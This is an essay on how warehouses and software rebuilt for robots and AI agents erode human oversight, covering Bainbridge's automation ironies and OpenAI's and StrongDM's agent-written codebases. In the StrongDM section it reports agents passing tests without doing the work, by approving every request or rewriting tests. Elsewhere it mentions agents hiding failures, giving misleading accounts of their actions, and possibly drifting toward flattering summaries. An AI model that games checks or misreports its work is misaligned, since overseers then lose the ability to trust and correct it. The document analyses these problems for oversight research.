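# Environments rebuilt for machines and what happens to human oversight

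## What it means to rebuild a place or a program for machines

Companies increasingly lay out warehouses, factories, mines, markets and software for robots and AI systems instead of for the people who used to work there. This can make the machines faster and cheaper to run. It also affects what people can find out about the work and how easily they can stop it when something goes wrong. Grocery warehouses show the difference well because some are built for people and others for robots, and both hold much the same goods.

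Where people collect the orders, the layout is designed around the human body. Grocers often put fast-selling goods in the "golden zone", between the picker's waist and shoulders. Loske, Koreis and Klumpp (2022), in *Golden zone storage assignment and picking performance*, analysed about 1.57 million picks by 156 workers in one German warehouse and found, against expectation, that golden-zone picks were 2.55% slower than picks from ground level. The arrangement may do more to reduce back strain than to save time. Lavender, Sun and colleagues (2021) note in *Ergonomic considerations when slotting piece-pick operations in distribution centers* that many managers also sort stock by product family and by how easily it crushes. Someone new to such a building could guess where the shampoo is, and would notice a bottle of wine in the middle of it. In the paper's experiment, seventeen women lifted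 jars from seven shelf heights, reading a shelf label aloud before each lift, as pickers in real distribution centres do to check that they have the right place.

Ocado, a British online grocer, built its warehouse at Erith, in south-east London, around robots. *Hives of activity*, a September 2020 article in the engineering magazine Ingenia, describes bins stacked up to 21 deep under a grid of rails. More than 1,700 robots run along the top of each grid and lift the bins out with grabbers. They pass each other at eight metres a second with less than ten millimetres to spare. Control software places each bin according to when it expects an order to need it, based on factors such as the weather, promotions and celebrity chefs' recipes, so ten brands of kitchen roll are not stored side by side. At the time, people still filled the orders, at pick stations where robots brought them the bins.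 The gains were large, with Erith throwing away one item in 6,000 where an ordinary supermarket might throw away three in 100. But a visitor looking down at the grid could not have told where the kitchen roll was or why it was there.

### Enveloping

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind of rebuilding "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, extended the term to cover reshaping surroundings so that machines of limited ability can work in them. His simplest example is the dishwasher. It cannot tell a plate from a saucepan, but it doesn't need to, because it is sold with its envelope, a waterproof box with racks. Factories did the same on a larger scale, inside buildings tailored to their machines. A retailer can now buy a warehouse's robots and their envelope together too.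 AutoStore's *Solution FAQs* describe a grid of tightly packed bins with robots on top, similar to Ocado's, which the company fits to each customer's building.

Floridi divided AI research into an engineering half, which tries to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour, and a cognitive half, which tries to produce intelligence itself. In his view the first had succeeded and the second had got nowhere; the robot companions of the day had, he wrote, "the intelligence of a toaster". Drones and driverless vehicles were getting around with less and less trouble, he argued, because the "around" had changed. People had spent decades adapting the world to the machines without quite realising it. He also saw a risk that people would end up adjusting themselves to surroundings made for machines, because that would be the best way, or the only one, to make things work.

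His low view of AI's abilities is out of date. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. According to Anthropic, its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the output.

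Enveloping has so far spread to new places, including the web, even though stronger machines should need less of it if the reason for it is that machines are weak. The new users on the web are AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human input. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes them as the product of a decades-old ambition to build software that does complex or costly work on people's behalf. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argued that neither the pages made for users nor the connections made for programmers suit agents, and called for a new kind of interface designed for them. A year later, *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) made a similar case, arguing that an agent's success depends on the website as well as on the model.

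These calls for rebuilding do not measure how much of it has happened. They still rest partly on machines' weaknesses, since agents get lost in page layouts that people manage easily. But surroundings also limit capable machines. Paul Clarke, then Ocado's chief technology officer, told Ingenia that robots dodging one another on their own could never have reached the throughput the company needed. Ocado reached it with a purpose-built grid and software that plans all the robots' moves together. Cleverer robots in ordinary aisles might not have done as well.

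### How people check a program

Software can differ in the same way as the two warehouses. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) contrasts programs built for people, which have pages and forms and tolerate vague input, with programs built for agents, which offer a set of operations with strict rules for input. Designers aim for ease of use in the first kind and reliability in the second, which may have nothing for a person to look at.

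The code underneath matters more for oversight. A software project keeps its code, documents and change history in a repository. A developer who wants to change something normally prepares a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can check before anyone merges it into the shared version. In code review, colleagues read the proposal, comment on it and ask for corrections. This catches mistakes and means that at least two people know roughly how each part of the program works. Agents can now write, submit and review changes, and OpenAI has tried out a repository that agents wrote.

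### Legible to whom?

Legibility is how easily a given reader, human or machine, can find out what a place or program contains, what it does and why. The same place can be clear to one reader and baffling to another. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott applied this idea to governments. Early states knew little about their subjects' land, wealth or even names, so officials who wanted to tax and conscript people worked to make society readable from a distance, and changed it in the process.

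His central example is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber, and so how much revenue, a forest would yield. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants across a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree and used the number of nails left over to work out the count. Mathematicians calculated the volume of wood in a standard tree, and foresters drew up tables from the results. After measuring the forest, the foresters began to make it match the tables, clearing the underbrush and planting a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of the same age. A chief forester could now tell what was in his forest from maps and tables without visiting it, and an inexperienced crew could work it by following a few written rules.

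The first planting did extremely well, and because a crop could take eighty years to mature, the success lasted a long time. But over two or three generations of pure spruce, production fell by 20 to 30%. The soil had thinned, and pests that live on spruce had multiplied. The peasants had lost out from the start, because the old mixed forest had given them grazing, food and medicines, none of which appeared in any table.

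Scott found the same pattern in cities. Bruges in 1500 confused strangers but was clear to anyone who had grown up there. In Chicago, a policeman can find an address on the grid without a local guide. Baron Haussmann, who rebuilt Paris between 1853 and 1869, built boulevards partly so that troops could get from their barracks to rebellious districts. He also added aqueducts and better sewers, and the city became healthier for the residents he did not push out of the centre. Scott accepted simplification itself but objected to planners who left no room for what he called *mētis*, the knowledge that comes only from practice. He argued that every workplace depends on it, which is why workers can nearly halt production by following the rules exactly and doing nothing else.

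The officials in Scott's cases simplified things so that people could read them. At Erith, the arrangement of the bins serves control software instead, and it is far too intricate for anyone to follow by eye. Ocado's engineers keep a digital twin, a software copy of the site, in which they can replay the warehouse's data and trace faults. This makes the grid fairly legible to them, but their position is something like the chief forester's, because they can see only what the system records.

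Rebuilding can also make a place easier for people to inspect and manage. To get honey from a straw hive, beekeepers usually had to drive off the bees and often destroyed the colony. The modern hive, another of Scott's examples, holds the comb in removable frames, so the keeper can inspect the colony and take only as much honey as it can spare.

### What oversight requires, and how people lose it

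Human oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, understand it, judge it and intervene in time. People can easily have some of these abilities without the others. If a warehouse starts sending out orders without milk, a supervisor first has to notice, then find out whether a robot has failed or a forecast was wrong, and then decide whether the fault is bad enough to justify stopping the grid and delaying every other order. Someone then has to be able to stop the grid before the vans leave. A supervisor who has a stop button but doesn't understand the fault can only guess when to press it, and understanding the fault is no more useful without a way to stop the grid.

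The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and cannot do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough. They regard approval without comprehension as meaningless.

A rebuilt environment can weaken oversight in four ways, most obviously by keeping people out. Nobody can walk through stacks that have no aisles between them, or stand safely on rails where robots pass a centimetre apart. Workers in an ordinary warehouse can notice a leaking carton on the way to fetch something else and pick it up. On a robot grid, finding and removing that carton depends on equipment that someone thought to install.

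Information can also be made for machines. In *Enveloping the World*, a later conference abstract, Floridi observed that in heavily enveloped settings such as financial markets, machine-readable data are sometimes the only data. A person with complete access to the records may then still need software to interpret them, and has to trust that software as well. Something similar is happening to programmers. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that his colleagues were coming to depend on AI models "even to perceive the world" and that he himself barely looked at raw code.

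Even when people can understand what machines do, they may be unable to keep up with the speed and volume of the work. The software that steers Ocado's robots can complete three million routing calculations a second, far too many for anyone to approve individually. In software development, the main problem is volume. Bodkin and colleagues think it is likely to overwhelm reviewers well before AI produces work beyond human comprehension, which researchers had long worried about. Most pull requests in a repository might go unread even if all of them were readable. Better cameras or clearer code do little to help a reviewer with several hundred proposals waiting.

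Finally, people lose skills they don't use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that this is one reason automation can make a system harder to oversee. In more recent randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. These developers failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one, but a supervisor who never had the skill is in no better position than one who has forgotten it. The problem is easy to miss because nobody needs the skill until the machine fails.

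### Four views of what follows

Some writers, including Bodkin and colleagues, think oversight erodes as machines take over more of the work, because people see and understand less of it until their approval is a formality. Others think oversight moves to goals and results, so that people can leave the inner workings alone and "steer by intent and monitor by exception", in the words of Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Defenders of enveloping argue that a machine in an enclosed space is easier to control, because people can decide beforehand what goes in, what may come out and how far the machine can reach. The most hopeful view is that there is little conflict between the needs of machines and people, since the clear labels, explicit rules and current documents that help an agent find its way also help a person.

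## The argument that human oversight erodes

People who think oversight erodes do not usually blame anyone for deciding to give it up. They describe a series of sensible decisions, each making the next one easier, that leaves people nominally in charge of something they can no longer follow. Different writers supply different parts of the series. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Machines take over the routine work because they do it faster or more cheaply.
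2. Owners refit the surroundings to get more out of the machines, as Ocado did by building a grid without aisles.
3. People lose daily contact with the work and see reports about it instead.
4. Their understanding fades, and newcomers never acquire it.
5. They go on approving what the machines do but can no longer tell good work from bad, so their approval becomes a formality.
6. Going back becomes too costly, because the skilled people have left and the building or the code suits only machines.

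By the time anyone notices that approval has become a formality, the people who could have fixed the problem may have left.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychological part of the argument is more than forty years old. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which investigators attributed partly to operators' errors, many managers and regulators wanted to take operators out of such systems altogether. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why that would not remove the problem. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, and automation prepares people badly for both.

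Experiments on vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do, since they have no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to reject.

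Taking over manual control is no easier. Experienced operators can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while novices make it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when taking over in an emergency, which calls for better than average skill. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone answering an alarm may not have that much time.

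Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained by running them by hand, which later operators would lack. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

In a 2017 tribute to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* that borrows its title, Strauch judged the problems she described still unresolved. Strauch, a former investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, drew on accidents as well as research. He cites a study by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one.

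Bainbridge thought the decline could be avoided. She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. Where they have to check a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer must work by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if that is not the most efficient way. Working this way reduces output, and the modern argument is largely about whether anyone will accept the loss.

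### The same problem with AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents and summarizes it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to get their own work done while checking that the agent does it safely, and the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission. After enough of these requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. They could instead check the agent's written reasoning, choice of tools and changes of plan, but the agent produces these faster than anyone can read them.

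Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts. In a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A developer relying on both shortcuts would not notice if an agent departed from its plan and wrote code with an error that no test covered.

Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop to Bainbridge's argument. A chemical plant's controls did not change because the operator was tired, but AI developers often train their systems on people's reactions and may count an approval as a success. If tired users readily approve confident summaries and hesitate over careful ones, later versions of the system may produce more confident summaries and leave out awkward details. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, supported by separate findings that users prefer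 models that flatter them and that agents sometimes conceal their failures, but they do not demonstrate the whole loop.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect a harder adjustment, but it doesn't show that people can't make it. Some of their evidence is also weak, such as programmers' accounts of their own boredom and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which is quite different from supervising an agent.

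### A threshold of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that as people's understanding fades, oversight tends to collapse rather than decline slightly each year. They define a "cognitive integrity threshold" as the least understanding a person in a given role needs to check an output beyond whether it looks plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when a task has gone outside safe limits. Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for weakness in another. People below the threshold still sign things off, but without providing real oversight.

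On this account, oversight collapses suddenly because the AI normally makes up for what its supervisor no longer knows. Suppose agents have maintained a payroll program for two years. The finance team approves every change, and everyone receives the right pay. Then a new tax rule produces wrong payments for part-time staff. To fix the program safely, someone has to know why it handles part-time staff separately, and nobody on the team has known that since the first year. More reliable AI can make this worse, since people learn from failures and would see fewer of them.

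Lin and colleagues argue for the threshold but do not measure it or give its level for any job. A simpler explanation for the sudden collapse could be that understanding declines steadily but the loss goes unnoticed until something tests it. In that case, employers could track the decline with the unaided checks that Lin and colleagues recommend, such as asking developers to diagnose a planted bug without AI. If there is a sharp threshold, a team might pass such a check in March and be unable to work without AI by June.

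### Two firms and the price of staying readable

Competition makes it hard for an owner who accepts all this to pay for people to keep up. Suppose two firms sell similar accounting software and each earns £10 million a year before any of the following costs. Keeping the process readable to people, with clearly laid-out code and staff who read the changes, costs £2 million. A firm that stops can cut its prices and release features sooner, which takes £3 million of business from a rival that carries on. But it lets through mistakes that cost it an average of £3 million a year. The table shows each firm's yearly profit in millions of pounds, with firm A's first.

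| | Firm B stays readable | Firm B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stays readable** | 8, 8 | 5, 10 |
| **Firm A stops** | 10, 5 | 7, 7 |

Firm A earns £2 million more by stopping, whatever firm B does, and the same is true for firm B. So both stop and earn £7 million each, although they would have earned £8 million each if both had carried on. Knowing this in advance doesn't help either of them, because a firm that carries on alone earns only £5 million.

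The figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends on how much undetected mistakes cost each firm. If they cost less than £2 million, neither firm gains by staying readable. If they cost more than £5 million, which is the £2 million saved plus the £3 million of business gained, each firm does better to stay readable whatever its rival does. Between those amounts, each firm does better to stop, even though both end up worse off than if both had stayed readable. The firms don't count losses that fall on customers or the public, so both may stop even when the total damage is far greater than the saving.

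*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models that last problem. As computing gets cheaper, so does automating a task, but checking the result still takes experienced people's time. Agents can therefore do more and more work that people don't have time to check. Firms profit from using this unchecked work because they keep the gains while others share the risk. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar trap with a different harm, in which firms replace workers who are also their customers and lose their spending. Firms in that model collectively automate more than is good for them, even though each can see the damage.

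Both results come from models, but the cost of oversight is real. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive and can undercut the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. It is less certain that competition always punishes a firm that pays for oversight. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay with an early version of the argument, describes a scenario in which companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind and auditors can no longer make sense of those that do. But it acknowledges that industries have sometimes raced to improve their standards, and that competition differs between industries. A bank might pay extra for accounting software that somebody can vouch for. In the example, enough customers like that would shrink or reverse the £3 million advantage, and a law that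 made firms pay for the harm they cause would raise the cost of mistakes. A rule requiring both firms to stay readable would remove the temptation altogether, if someone could enforce it.

### When institutions stop needing people

Competition might lead firms to give up human oversight, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why people might not regain it. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to educate them and listen to them, and it also needs them as soldiers and officials. "Rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, many more institutions could come to depend less on people and find them easier to ignore.

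The same reasoning applies to a readable workplace. A grocer labels its shelves because its pickers have to read the labels, so no law is needed. Once robots do the picking, the only people who might still want readable shelves are outsiders such as inspectors, who have to press the company for something it used to provide for its own convenience.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a related argument with a mathematical model, in which the value of human cooperation falls to zero as AI systems stop depending on people. Competition among many AI systems does not prevent this, because it affects the price of what people offer but doesn't create demand for it.

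The example of rentier states supports a weaker claim, because Kulveit and colleagues describe such states as more independent of their citizens, not as indifferent to them. A company without staff still needs customers, and it must still obey the law unless its influence over lawmakers grows too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. A serious accident could interrupt that progress and give people a chance to change course.

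### Which steps people have observed

The first two steps have happened in some places. The building at Erith was made for the robots that move its goods, and AI writes most of the new code at several leading AI companies.

Loss of contact also appears at those companies, mainly in what individuals report about themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These reports come from a few people at companies that have adopted AI unusually fast.

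The evidence that understanding fades is suggestive. Programmers use the term "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between the code a team runs and the code its members understand. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an account by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey of a student team that, in week seven or eight, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. Willison recognised the problem from his own projects with AI. Student teams could lose track of their code before AI, so we can't tell from this account how much the tools contributed, although the experiments by Shen and Tamkin point the same way.

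Better tools might prevent this loss of understanding. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers a map of their program's main parts that updated as an agent changed the code, while another eight had only a chat window. The two groups scored about the same on the main test of comprehension. Those with the map better understood how the parts were related and trusted the agent less, but found the work more mentally demanding. This is weak evidence that the map helps, and the trial can't show how much understanding developers lost by using an agent, because every participant used one.

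The developers' shortcuts and a fall in human review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects suggest that approval has become less careful in at least some settings. The further claim that approval has become a formality is an inference, because reviewers who comment less may have stopped reading or may have found fewer problems.

The claim that reversal becomes too costly is mostly a prediction, and it is probably truer of buildings than of software. The owner of a robot grid who wanted human pickers back would have to rebuild it or find another warehouse. Agents might be able to rewrite a tangled program so that people can follow it, perhaps quite cheaply, but someone would have to check that the new version did the same job.

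Expertise may be the hardest thing to restore. Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which firms automate the routine work that beginners used to learn from, and so stop training the experts who could later check the machines. This is Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators, applied to office work. The full effect would appear only as today's experts retire, so it is still a forecast. Firms could avoid it by paying beginners to practise work that a machine already does, but a firm that did so would have the same problem as one that keeps its code readable.

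The whole sequence also matters less where people can stop a system with little loss. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for such processes, which gives people time to work out what went wrong. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so its crew need to understand the fault while it is happening.

### Compiled code and other things nobody reads

One objection to the whole argument is that people already rely on a great deal they do not understand. A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. Programmers once wrote those instructions directly. When most of them stopped, they kept control of their software and had more time to think about what it should do.

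Lin and colleagues accept part of this. They argue that handing over a task is different from giving up the ability to govern it. Developers don't need to memorise a language's syntax, but they need to know which conditions must always hold, how the system can fail and why its designers built it as they did. A compiler takes away none of this knowledge, because people still write the source code and can go back to it.

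A compiler also follows fixed rules. The language defines what each statement means, so the programmer can usually trace a fault to the source code. An agent, however, has to interpret its instructions. If told to make an online checkout faster, it might compress the pictures or remove a fraud check that takes two seconds, and either would satisfy the request. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, observe that designers do not write an AI system's behaviour into its code, and that people cannot yet read it from the system's enormous array of parameters.

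Human employees also interpret vague requests, and managers don't read everything their staff produce, but a manager can ask the employee who removed the fraud check why they did it. If one agent wrote the change and another reviewed it, there may be no employee who can explain it, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour.

An agent becomes more like a compiler as the request becomes more exact. A team could state how fast the checkout must be, which fraud checks must stay and what should happen when a payment fails. The agent would then have much less to decide, and the team would have less reason to read every line of the agent's code.

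## The argument for supervising specifications and results instead of code

Some developers work entirely by telling agents exactly what they want and testing the results. They set limits for the agents, which write, test and often approve the code. Supporters compare this to running a large engineering department, whose head sets goals and looks at results without reading everyone's work.

The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro sorts AI-assisted programming into levels that run from "spicy autocomplete" to level 5, the "Dark Factory", where nobody looks at the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) traces the name to factories that run in the dark because robots do not need to see. In February 2026, two teams published accounts of software they had built at or near that level.

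### OpenAI's agent-written repository

In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI started an empty repository and decided that no person would write any of its code. Lopopolo (2026) described the result five months later in *Harness engineering*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written about a million lines, including tests, documentation and the team's own tools. Three engineers, later seven, had directed it through roughly 1,500 pull requests, about 3.5 per engineer per day. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

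In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, a podcast interview, he said that for the first month and a half the work went ten times slower than if he had done it himself. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what tool or information it lacked and had it build the missing piece, rather than writing the code themselves.

Lopopolo calls this harness engineering. A harness is everything around an agent that steers it, such as the documents it reads, the tools it can use and the checks its code must pass. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) credits him with coining the term. *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026), a memo on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, suggests Lopopolo may have taken the word from a blog post by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, since it appears only once in the text of Lopopolo's article.

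The most visible part of OpenAI's harness is a short file called AGENTS.md, which the agent receives with every task. The team first put all its instructions there, but they took up too much of the limited text that an agent can work with at one time, and Codex could not identify which rules mattered most or which were out of date. The engineers cut the file to about 100 lines and made it a guide to a docs directory, which holds design decisions, product specifications, current and finished plans, a list of known shortcuts to fix later, and a quality grade for each part of the program. Automatic checks confirm that the documents are up to date and link to one another properly. Another agent regularly looks for pages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. All this has to be in the repository because Codex can't read anything outside it. If the engineers settle a design question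 in a chat, the agent can't use the decision until somebody records it there.

The program also has a rigid structure. Each business area, such as the app's settings, has the same layers in a fixed order, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Services that every area needs, such as login, come in through a single interface. Linters, programs that scan code for rule violations, reject code that breaks this structure. Codex wrote the linters too, and it follows the repair instructions in their error messages. Other rules cover names, file sizes and the format of logs. Within these limits, Codex may solve a problem in any way.

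As the number of changes grew, the engineers could not keep up with testing the app by hand. They enabled Codex to start a separate copy of the app for each change, click through it, take screenshots and search its logs. An engineer can now ask for the app to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure whether it does. When Codex fixes a bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the app working.

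Codex then reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until the reviewers are satisfied. People may read the pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own work. Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails only some of the time, the team often reruns it instead of holding up the change. According to Latent Space, the agent writing the code at first accepted every reviewer comment, and some changes never settled. The team told the reviewing agents to favour merging and leave out minor points, and let the writing agent postpone or reject comments.

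Lopopolo wrote that the repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility". The team accepts that the code does not always suit human tastes, as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to later agents. As an example of this approach, he told Latent Space that when the app's first users had performance problems, an engineer spent an afternoon with Codex building a tool to display the app's performance records. Lopopolo came to think this was a mistake, because Codex could have read the records itself and produced the answer in five minutes. He is probably right about the time, but an engineer who receives only the answer has less information to work with if it is wrong.

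It is also uncertain whether such a program will stay coherent. Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They later wrote their standards into the repository as rules and set agents to look for violations and propose small corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo wrote that the team did not yet know how "architectural coherence evolves over years" when agents write everything. He also warned that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment.

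### Seventy pull requests a week

The team's output kept rising. Latent Space reports that when the engineers returned from their winter holiday to a newer model, they went from 3.5 pull requests a day each to between five and ten, with no other work on the repository. By June 2026 each engineer's rate had reached 70 a week, according to Tessl. That is about four times the original rate, and a great deal more for seven people to keep track of. Tessl gives the starting rate as 3.5 a week, which would imply a twentyfold increase, but Lopopolo's article gives it as 3.5 a day, and only that rate fits a total of 1,500 pull requests in five months.

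The team keeps track of the agents' work mostly by sampling. By the time of the podcast, people did most of their reviewing after the code had merged, and Lopopolo used a sample to judge where the agents were struggling. Because the product is a desktop app, a person still has to decide when to release a new version, and someone must first approve a basic test of it.

Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had "lost track very often" of the state of the code. Once, a colleague replaced the connection through which Codex controlled the app, and Lopopolo used the new one without knowing. He later told Tessl that he found this shocking. The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely so that the engineers can tell one another how the system now works. Seven people who only had to set goals and look at results would hardly need to meet for so long. This suggests that the engineers still have to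 understand the program to direct the agents, and that they now get some of that understanding by talking instead of reading code.

Engineers' attention was still the bottleneck. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *Codex 编排的开源规范*, OpenAI's announcement of a system called Symphony, that most engineers could manage only three to five agent sessions at once before forgetting what each was doing. Symphony gives every open task on a project board its own agent and restarts agents that crash or get stuck. A person reviews the agent's work at the end, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026). On some OpenAI teams, the number of merged pull requests rose by 500%.

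In exchange, the engineers gave up the chance to correct an agent halfway through a task, and some results missed the point completely. They responded by adding a check or an instruction to improve the next attempt, rather than patching the results by hand. Engineers still work directly with Codex on problems that are vague or need strong judgement. Kotliarskyi and colleagues also describe product managers and designers who request a feature and get back a video of it running in the real product. The video shows them whether they got what they asked for, but not what else the agent changed.

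### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, a company whose software controls who can use a firm's computer systems, set stricter rules. Its AI team began with three people in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, explains that people on the team may neither write nor review code. He traces the idea to late 2024, when he noticed that a program began to improve as agents worked on it for long stretches using a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Until then, the agents' errors had accumulated until the program collapsed.

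The team could make little progress without tests, and the agents soon found ways to pass them without doing the work. Suppose a test checks that Ana, who works in finance, can open the accounts folder. Code that approves every request will pass, but it will also let everyone else in. If the test is in the same repository as the code, an agent can also rewrite the test to match whatever the code does.

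To solve this, StrongDM wrote "scenarios", which describe a user's task from start to finish, and kept many of them outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to held-out data in machine learning, the examples that developers keep back during training and use afterwards to test whether a model has learned a general pattern or memorised the answers. Similarly, an agent cannot tailor its code to a scenario it has never seen. One scenario might move Ana from finance to sales and then check that she can open the sales files but no longer the accounts, so code that always answers "yes" would fail.

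The team also stopped scoring results as pass or fail, because much of its software contains AI and the same request can produce different results each time. Instead, it estimates what fraction of all the runs through all the scenarios would probably satisfy the user, often with an AI model as the judge, and calls this "satisfaction". If 100 scenarios run ten times each and 970 of the 1,000 runs would satisfy the user, satisfaction is 97%. This suits software whose results vary, but the percentage doesn't measure how serious the failures are. The other 30 runs might produce clumsy welcome messages or let a dismissed employee open the payroll.

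Running so many scenarios against real services would be slow and expensive, and sometimes dangerous. StrongDM therefore had agents build the Digital Twin Universe, a set of working imitations of Slack, Jira, three Google products and the login service Okta. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that the team gave its agents each service's public documentation to work from. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, aimed to make each one fully compatible with the popular software packages that other programs use to connect to the real service. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour. When Willison visited in October 2025, simulated testers were already working through scenarios. A screenshot from the following month shows invented employees introducing themselves in the imitation Slack before they ask for access to other imitation systems.

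The team justifies never reading the code by analogy with AI models. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares source code to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which developers judge by what the model does. But researchers treat weights as opaque only because they lack a good way to read them, while StrongDM's agents write in ordinary programming languages that anyone with the skill can read. The company has published the code of one of its tools, about 32,000 lines, so outsiders can read it too. For another tool, Attractor, it published only three specification documents for readers to give to their own agents.

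### Why supporters accept unread code

The two teams' case rests largely on the limits of human attention. A million lines in 1,500 pull requests averages nearly 700 lines per request. At 3.5 requests a day, each of OpenAI's engineers would have had over 2,300 lines to read, not counting lines that agents later replaced. If they read 300 lines an hour, that would take the whole working day. At 70 pull requests a week, reading one day's code would take four working days. The team could have produced less, but any team that wants the speed has to leave most of the code unread and decide where people's time is most useful. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), which a member of the StrongDM team published three months after McCarthy's account, assigns that time to deciding what should exist, how much risk is acceptable and what would count as proof.

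Another argument is that when an agent can repair a fault in minutes, delaying many good changes to catch one bad one may do more harm than letting it through. Lopopolo admits that merging with so few checks would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly. But a team's speed matters less than the harm a fault does before someone notices it. A misplaced button annoys a few people until an agent moves it. If a fault in access software lets a dismissed employee copy customer records, repairing it ten minutes later doesn't get the records back. The argument suits an internal desktop app, with a person approving each release, much better than a product like StrongDM's.

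The strongest reason is that a written rule applies to every line of code at once. A human reviewer who spots a network request with no time limit fixes that request, and may miss the next one. When a missing time limit set off an alert at OpenAI, Lopopolo asked Codex to add it and to update the reliability documents to require one for every network request. Agents could then apply the rule whenever they wrote or reviewed code. A Latent Space interviewer objected that the author of such a rule may not have thought of the exceptions. Lopopolo answered that the agents' instructions allow them to push back. That helps if the agent recognises the exception. Otherwise, the mistake spreads as widely as a good rule would, and people who do not read the code will learn of it from its effects.

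### How to tell whether the software works

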